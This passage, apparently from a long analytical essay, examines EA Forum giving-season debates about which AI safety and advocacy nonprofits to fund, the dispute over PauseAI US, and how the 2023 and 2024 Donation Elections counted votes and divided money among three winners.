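| Would fund with more money | Control AI, Existential Risk Observatory, Lightcone Infrastructure, PauseAI Global, Sentinel |
| Would fund with a lot more money, but perhaps after other causes | AI Policy Institute, CEEALAR, Center for Human-Compatible AI, Manifund |
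| Might fund with a lot more money | METR, CivAI, Centre for the Governance of AI, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Centre for Long-Term Policy, Simon Institute, AI Standards Lab |
| Would not fund | Stop AI, Horizon Institute for Public Service, Future Society, Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Center for Long-Term Resilience |

The Midas Project was not among the 28.

Dickens's most controversial criterion was a rule of thumb against funding anything that Open Philanthropy had funded. Dickens was 80% confident that Open Philanthropy had bad judgement on AI policy. One reader called the rule bizarre, since an organisation does not become worse because a funder with different views also likes it. Dickens replied that a grant from Open Philanthropy was only weak to moderate evidence, and that it stopped mattering once you looked at what a group did. The inclusion of Palisade,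 which studies dangerous AI behaviour, in Dickens's top five supports that reply. Open Philanthropy had recently recommended a grant to Palisade, as the employee who investigated the grant pointed out, so a strict version of the rule would have excluded it.

Dickens relied on public information and made some mistakes as a result. Dickens wrote that MIRI planned to address the general public and not policymakers, then corrected this after its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, said it did both. Dickens also described the Centre for the Governance of AI as doing mostly technical research, when it does far more policy work. One commenter said that reviewers should let organisations check a draft first, especially as policy groups often cannot discuss their work in public. Dickens had considered this but decided that contacting 28 organisations would take too long. Another reader, who used to do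 it with a spreadsheet and template emails, thought it quite manageable. Checking would have been worth some effort, because many people read only the first version of a review and miss the corrections.

The ranking is most useful to people who share Dickens's preference for confrontational advocacy. One reader said it was negatively correlated with their own views but still praised parts of the analysis. *The Big Nonprofits Post*, Zvi Mowshowitz's guide for donors, advises readers to rely on their own theory of what works, especially for AI policy. Because Dickens gave reasons, a reader who preferred policy research could follow that advice and use the same review to reach a different answer.

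### Does PauseAI US do more harm than good?

The harshest reply to Dickens came from someone raising money for the AI Safety and Governance Fund, another of the top five. This critic thought PauseAI US was likely to do net harm and recommended giving elsewhere. Their main example was a February 2024 protest against OpenAI "working with the Pentagon". According to the critic, OpenAI was only working on open-source cybersecurity tools with a defence research agency and discussing suicide prevention among veterans. Some protesters felt misled when they found out. Dickens had already read the critic's exchange with Elmore and was troubled by it, but thought the matter less serious than the critic did. Dickens argued that PauseAI US was less competent than an ideal protest group but better than most that could exist.

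A few days later, Eevee (2024) posted *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* to ask Forum users for more objections. Many of the answers were about whether a pause was a good idea at all, which no facts about PauseAI US as an organisation could settle. Matthew Barnett argued that AI would bring large benefits, so delaying it for five years would be wrong if that cut extinction risk by only 0.001 percentage points, but might be right if it cut the risk by 10 points. Greg Colbourn and Søren Elverlin thought the reduction would be around 10 points or more.

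Other critics doubted the group's methods. Marcus Abramovitch called its protests juvenile and said protesters called the heads of AI companies evil. When asked for evidence, Abramovitch linked to a video in which protesters chanted that the executives were "reckless", and admitted possibly misremembering. Ben West thought "reckless" was a tame thing to shout at a protest. Matrice Jacobine argued that the group was copying the climate movement without the scientific consensus that movement has, and that allies such as copyright campaigners would pull the group towards policies with little effect on extinction risk. Elmore replied only once in the thread, the following May, saying that campaigning helps create a consensus, partly by countering what industry says.

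Elmore had answered some of the other concerns during the funding appeal. Elmore argued that the coalition did not have to choose between people worried about jobs, deepfakes or extinction, because all of them could support a pause. Even if nobody ever signed a treaty, the group would probably have most of its impact by making moderate safety laws look more acceptable. So a donor can support PauseAI US without believing that a pause is achievable or even ideal, but has to believe that radical demands make moderate ones more popular. Radical demands could also discredit the moderate ones.

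An anonymous commenter said the group lacked experience in Washington and that two well-connected lobbyists would be better value. De Simone had met with about 60 state legislative offices during successful environmental campaigns in Massachusetts and California, though that is not the same as knowing Congress. De Simone reported that many congressional offices had never heard of the risk of losing control of AI. If so, even a fairly junior lobbyist could be useful by being the first to explain it.

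Dickens planned to donate to PauseAI but wrote in the same thread that there was not much evidence that protests work, and that if violent protests backfire, some peaceful ones might too. After reviewing the better studies, Dickens wrote in June 2025 that these two worries had been mistaken and that peaceful protests do seem to work. That weakens a general objection to protesting, but it does not address the complaint about the Pentagon protest, which was about accuracy.

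### MIRI and CAIS

MIRI, which began as a technical research institute and later turned towards warning the public and governments, was a candidate in the 2023 Donation Election. In *Meet the candidates in the Forum's Donation Election (2023)*, Lizka Vaintrob (2023) summarised how it would use extra donations as "More technical research and public outreach", which would not have helped anyone judge what another $10,000 would do.

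In an end-of-year update on 3 December 2024, after the week had ended, MIRI said it had just over two years of reserves and was not running a formal fundraiser. Dickens's decision to put MIRI in the top five was therefore more a judgement of the quality of its work than of its need for money.

CAIS, a research and advocacy group, was not a candidate in 2023 and did not answer the open question in either year. It has no post in *Marginal Funding Week (Giving Season 2023)* or in *Giving Season (2024)*, the Forum's list for the whole following season. Its absence fits Dickens's view that the group was good but did not need donations.

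### What happened next

That view did not cover CAIS's separate political arm, the CAIS Action Fund. In October 2025 *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* listed both the Action Fund and PauseAI US as "actively looking for funding". PauseAI US had survived the funding gap it faced at the end of 2024. Another group on the list, the Secure AI Project, wanted individual donations of any size because having many donors would show that it had broad support.

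The Center for AI Policy ran out of money in 2025 and wound down. A supporter who looked into the reasons blamed hiring mistakes as well as funders who preferred research and set too high a bar for advocacy. The Midas Project's warning about legal risk proved justified in 2025, when OpenAI subpoenaed it and several other critics during OpenAI's lawsuit with Elon Musk and asked about their funding. That December, MIRI began its first formal fundraising campaign in six years, with a target of $6 million.

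Before the 2026 midterm elections, some people working in AI gave directly to candidates, which charities cannot do. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 162 donations from OpenAI employees, totalling more than $300,000, and found that many of the largest donors seemed to work in areas related to safety. The legal case for individual donors is strongest for donations to candidates, because the law caps what each person can give and a large funder cannot exceed that cap.

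## How the Donation Election turned votes into money

In both years, the Donation Election divided its fund among three winners in proportion to their final vote totals. The organisers changed the counting method after the first election, and the same preferences can produce different winners under the two methods.

### The two counting methods

In 2023, voters gave points to as many or as few candidates as they liked, ideally in the proportions in which they would have divided the money themselves. The organisers then counted the points in four steps:

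1. Scale each voter's points so that everyone's add up to the same total.
2. Add up the points for each candidate and remove the candidate with the fewest.
3. Scale up the remaining points of everyone who had supported that candidate, keeping the proportions between their other choices.
4. Repeat until three candidates remain.

If all of a voter's candidates had gone out, the organisers treated that voter's points as spread equally over the ones still in.

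In 2024, voters put candidates in order and could stop whenever they liked. The organisers used ranked-choice voting:

1. Count the first choices.
2. Remove the candidate with the fewest, and pass each of those votes to the voter's next choice still in the running.
3. Repeat until three candidates remain.

A ballot stopped counting once every candidate on it had gone out.

Suppose four voters have 100 points each and divide them among four charities like this:

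| Voter | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 30 | | |
| 2 | | 60 | 40 | |
| 3 | | | 40 | 60 |
| 4 | | | | 100 |
| **Total** | 70 | 90 | 80 | 160 |

The 2023 rule removes A, which has the lowest total. Voter 1's 70 points move to B, so B and D finish with 160 points each and C with 80. B and D would each get $400 of a $1,000 fund, and C would get $200.

The 2024 rule uses only the order of each voter's choices. Two voters rank D first, one ranks A first, one ranks B first, and nobody ranks C first, so C is eliminated. D gets $500, and A and B get $250 each. C gets nothing even though two of the four voters wanted to give it 40% of their money, while A gets a quarter of the fund with only one supporter.

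The organisers chose points in 2023 because a ranking cannot show that a voter thinks one charity should get 100 times as much as another. But splitting points could hurt a voter's favourite. One commenter imagined four candidates with 933, 977, 1,000 and 1,001 points, and one more voter who likes the bottom two. If that voter gives 60 points to their favourite, which is in last place, and 40 to the candidate above it, the two finish on 993 and 1,017 and the favourite is eliminated. If the voter gives the favourite all 100, it survives with 1,033. Few people seem to have concentrated their points this way. The median voter gave their top choice only twice as many points as their second.

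The 2024 ballot was simpler to fill in, and the Forum showed a running count once 100 people had voted. Voters could change their rankings as often as they liked, including for tactical reasons. The organisers said only that voting would end at some point on 3 December, to stop people waiting until the last minute.

### 2023: the LTFF comes fourth

In 2023, 341 people voted, about 8% of the Forum's monthly active users. The fund came to $34,856, including $5,000 in matching money from the CEA team that runs the Forum. The winners were Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that works on several causes; a fund for new charities that Charity Entrepreneurship helped start; and the EA Animal Welfare Fund, which makes grants to animal charities.

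| Candidate | Share of initial points | Voters who gave it points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | 13% | 41% | $12,847.75 |
| Charity Entrepreneurship's incubated charities fund | 9% | 37% | $11,351.11 |
| EA Animal Welfare Fund | 9% | 33% | $10,657.07 |
| LTFF | 10% | 28% | Last to go out |
| MIRI | 3% | 11% | Out in round 10 of 21 |

The LTFF started in second place but had fewer supporters than the three winners, so it gained less as other candidates were eliminated. When the EA Infrastructure Fund was eliminated, the LTFF gained more than twice as many points as any other candidate, but not enough to stay in the top three.

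The LTFF probably missed a place because its supporters, though keen, were too few, not because of the counting method. When the organisers roughly converted the points into rankings and counted those instead, the same three candidates won and the LTFF again came fourth. It reached the top three only when they counted how many voters had given each candidate at least 20% of their points.

Candidates working on catastrophic risks, including AI, received 22% of the initial points but none of the money, partly because only three candidates could win. If the organisers had divided the fund in proportion to initial points, the LTFF would have received about $3,500 and MIRI about $1,000. The organisers later considered dropping the limit, but worried about the cost of sending tiny sums to many charities.

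About 27% of voters gave no points to any of the three winners. The organisers split these voters' points equally among the three, which made the payouts slightly more even. Without those ballots, Rethink Priorities would have received about 38% of the fund instead of 37%.

### 2024: PauseAI US runs out of second choices

The number of voters grew to 485 in 2024, but the fund shrank. According to *2024 Donation Election Results* (2024), the winners were Rethink Priorities, the EA Animal Welfare Fund and the Shrimp Welfare Project. The organisers later raised the payouts to a total of $25,599 because they had miscalculated the matching money. That is about $53 per voter, compared with $102 in 2023.

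The LTFF and MIRI had not met the new entry rules, so neither was on the ballot. PauseAI US did best among the AI safety groups that stood. It had more first choices than two of the winners:

| Candidate | First choices | Ballots that ranked it | Final votes | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | 32 | 249 | 133 | $9,484 |
| EA Animal Welfare Fund | 60 | 251 | 116 | $8,271 |
| Shrimp Welfare Project | 36 | 260 | 110 | $7,844 |
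| Against Malaria Foundation | 44 | 187 | Out | None |
| PauseAI US | 43 | 166 | Out | None |
| Wild Animal Initiative | 24 | 192 | Out | None |

The final votes in the table are calculated from the payouts and the 359 ballots that still counted at the end. The other 126 voters, about 26% of the total, had not ranked any of the winners.

Rethink Priorities got about 100 of its 133 votes from eliminated candidates. PauseAI US had fewer votes to gain, because only 123 voters ranked it below first place, compared with 217 for Rethink Priorities. Jason, the Forum user who had questioned QURI's budget, pointed out during the voting that Rethink Priorities worked across causes. Someone whose favourite was a malaria, animal or AI charity could therefore comfortably rank it second. The last transfer fits this explanation. When the Against Malaria Foundation was eliminated, 27 of its votes went to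 Rethink Priorities, 11 to the EA Animal Welfare Fund and 10 to the Shrimp Welfare Project. Before that, the three had been almost level, with 106, 105 and 100 votes.

PauseAI US was also unusually divisive. Of the 44 people who ranked every candidate, ten put it last, twice as many as for any other charity. The commenter who counted these ballots thought the last places were mostly noise, and people who rank almost 40 charities may not be typical voters. Ranking PauseAI US last also hurt it no more than leaving it off the ballot. But the last places are consistent with the dispute over whether the group did more harm than good, and they help explain why so few supporters of other charities ranked it as a backup.

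A fault in the voting page may have affected some early ballots. On the first day the page could show only 30 candidates, so it left out a random few for each voter. Zach Stein-Perlman, who voted for AI groups, would have ranked The Midas Project about fifth but could not find it. The organisers fixed the fault the next day and suggested that early voters vote again. The omissions were random, so they probably did not favour any one cause.

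### Would a different count have changed the winners?

Several commenters disliked the 2024 method because it counts only each voter's top remaining choice. A charity that many people like but few put first can be eliminated early, as C was in the worked example. Wild Animal Initiative, which studies the welfare of wild animals, had this problem. More people ranked it than ranked the Against Malaria Foundation or PauseAI US, but only 24 put it first.

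One critic posted a recount of the 2024 ballots in the comments on Tremlett's 2025 announcement. The recount compared the candidates in pairs to see which one more voters preferred. The same three charities won, but in a different order. The Shrimp Welfare Project came first, with 50.3% preferring it to Rethink Priorities and 50.9% preferring it to the EA Animal Welfare Fund. The critic's own idea of dividing the money by these margins would have taken about $1,000 from Rethink Priorities and given most of it to the Shrimp Welfare Project. The objection to the method is sound, but the choice of method made little difference in 2024.

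The limit of three winners mattered more to AI safety. During the voting, Jason thought the top five, which then included PauseAI US and the Against Malaria Foundation, represented voters better than the top three. A split by first choices would have given PauseAI US only about $2,300 of the $150,000 it was asking for.

The organisers kept ranked-choice voting for 2025, when 314 people voted. The EA Animal Welfare Fund won $6,694, and the Shrimp Welfare Project and the Against Malaria Foundation won $4,260 each. Again, no AI safety group won money, although *Giving Season (2025)* (EA Forum, 2025) lists appeals that Apart Research and Talos Network published during that year's Marginal Funding Week.

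### Why people voted as they did

The clearest signs that a good funding post could win votes come from the 74 voters who explained their choices in 2023. Many mentioned Rethink Priorities' post about its funding needs. One gave the organization more points after reading that extra donations would pay for research on how to compare the welfare of different species. Another read most of the related Forum posts because of the election and decided to donate to Rethink Priorities as well.

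The comments also help explain why AI safety did badly with voters who cared about it. Some people who worked on catastrophic risks voted for other causes because they thought their own field needed people more than money. Others wanted to work on one cause and donate to another. One voter who worked on AI risk chose animal charities partly to show that the movement still cared about animals suffering now.

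Two of MIRI's supporters wanted it to pass the money on. One trusted its leaders to choose good grantmakers, and the other hoped it would fund theoretical researchers who were not on the ballot.

The following year, Tremlett (2024) invited voters to explain and discuss their rankings in *Donation Election Discussion Thread*. Many had looked for charities that Open Philanthropy would not fund. This mainly helped groups working on shrimp, insects and wild animals, which had lost support when Good Ventures withdrew from those areas, but it also helped PauseAI US. Sarah Cheng, who helped run the election, was generally sceptical of pausing AI but found Elmore's appeal "surprisingly convincing" and ranked the group first. Cheng also thought Forum users should fund charities that would struggle to raise money elsewhere.

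Other voters wanted more public pressure to slow AI down. Kenneth Diao ranked PauseAI US highly for this reason, though he was undecided about a pause. He left out every other AI group because none seemed committed enough to slowing progress. Ballots like his help explain why, when one AI safety group was eliminated, its votes did not always transfer to another.

With so many candidates, a well-known name was a big advantage, even though every charity had published a plan. Stein-Perlman had read none of the appeals and described an AI-focused ranking as basically a vote for MATS, probably the best-known group on it. Jason spent five to ten minutes on an initial ranking of 36 charities. Tyler Johnston, who ran The Midas Project and ranked it first, admitted to skipping most of the unfamiliar small groups.

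### Did it change where people gave?

The 2023 ballot asked voters whether the Forum's giving season had changed their donation priorities, and 32% said it had. Of those, 94 said their priorities had changed a bit, 14 noticeably and two totally. People who reported a change tended to give more points than other voters to the three winners and fewer to GiveDirectly, the EA Infrastructure Fund and MIRI. The discussion may have moved some people away from MIRI, but those who reported a change may also have differed from other voters to begin with.

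These answers are weak evidence about donations because people reported their own changes of mind and nobody checked what they later gave. Voting also differs from donating. In the 2024 thread, Jason noticed that the ranking did not match their own most recent donations, and suggested that people may take more risks with a shared fund than with their own money.

The voters were not a random sample of Forum users, let alone of the wider movement. In 2024, only people who had created an account before 22 October could vote. This stopped people from joining just to vote, but charities could still encourage existing users to take part. Jason worried that the result might partly reflect which organisations had done so, and would have trusted it more if long-standing contributors had voted the same way. One participant suggested that the result could show Open Philanthropy that it was out of step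 with the movement. Another replied that many people had deliberately voted for whatever Open Philanthropy was not funding, so the vote could not show how they would divide all of the movement's money.

The prizes were too small to pay for much by themselves. Rethink Priorities' $9,484 was less than a third of the cost of the cheapest project the organisers cited as an example of its work. The Shrimp Welfare Project's $7,844 would cover about a seventh of the cost of a stunner, and the charity already had the money for the stunners it planned to buy.

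Some of the money might have gone to charity anyway. *Donation Election Fund* told donors in 2025 that giving $20 was unlikely to add $40 to the pot, because others would probably use up the matching money quickly. It also said that the match might give the winners money already set aside for CEA. The same doubt applies to the $5,000 match in 2023, since CEA might have spent that money on other useful work.

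Direct donations were probably worth more to the charities than the election. Tremlett credited posts in the 2024 giving season with $130,000 to $150,000 in donations, five to six times that year's election fund. It is unclear how much of this donors would have given anyway, or how evenly it was spread. If the estimate includes the $90,000 bitcoin gift to PauseAI US, one donor gave at least 60% of the total.
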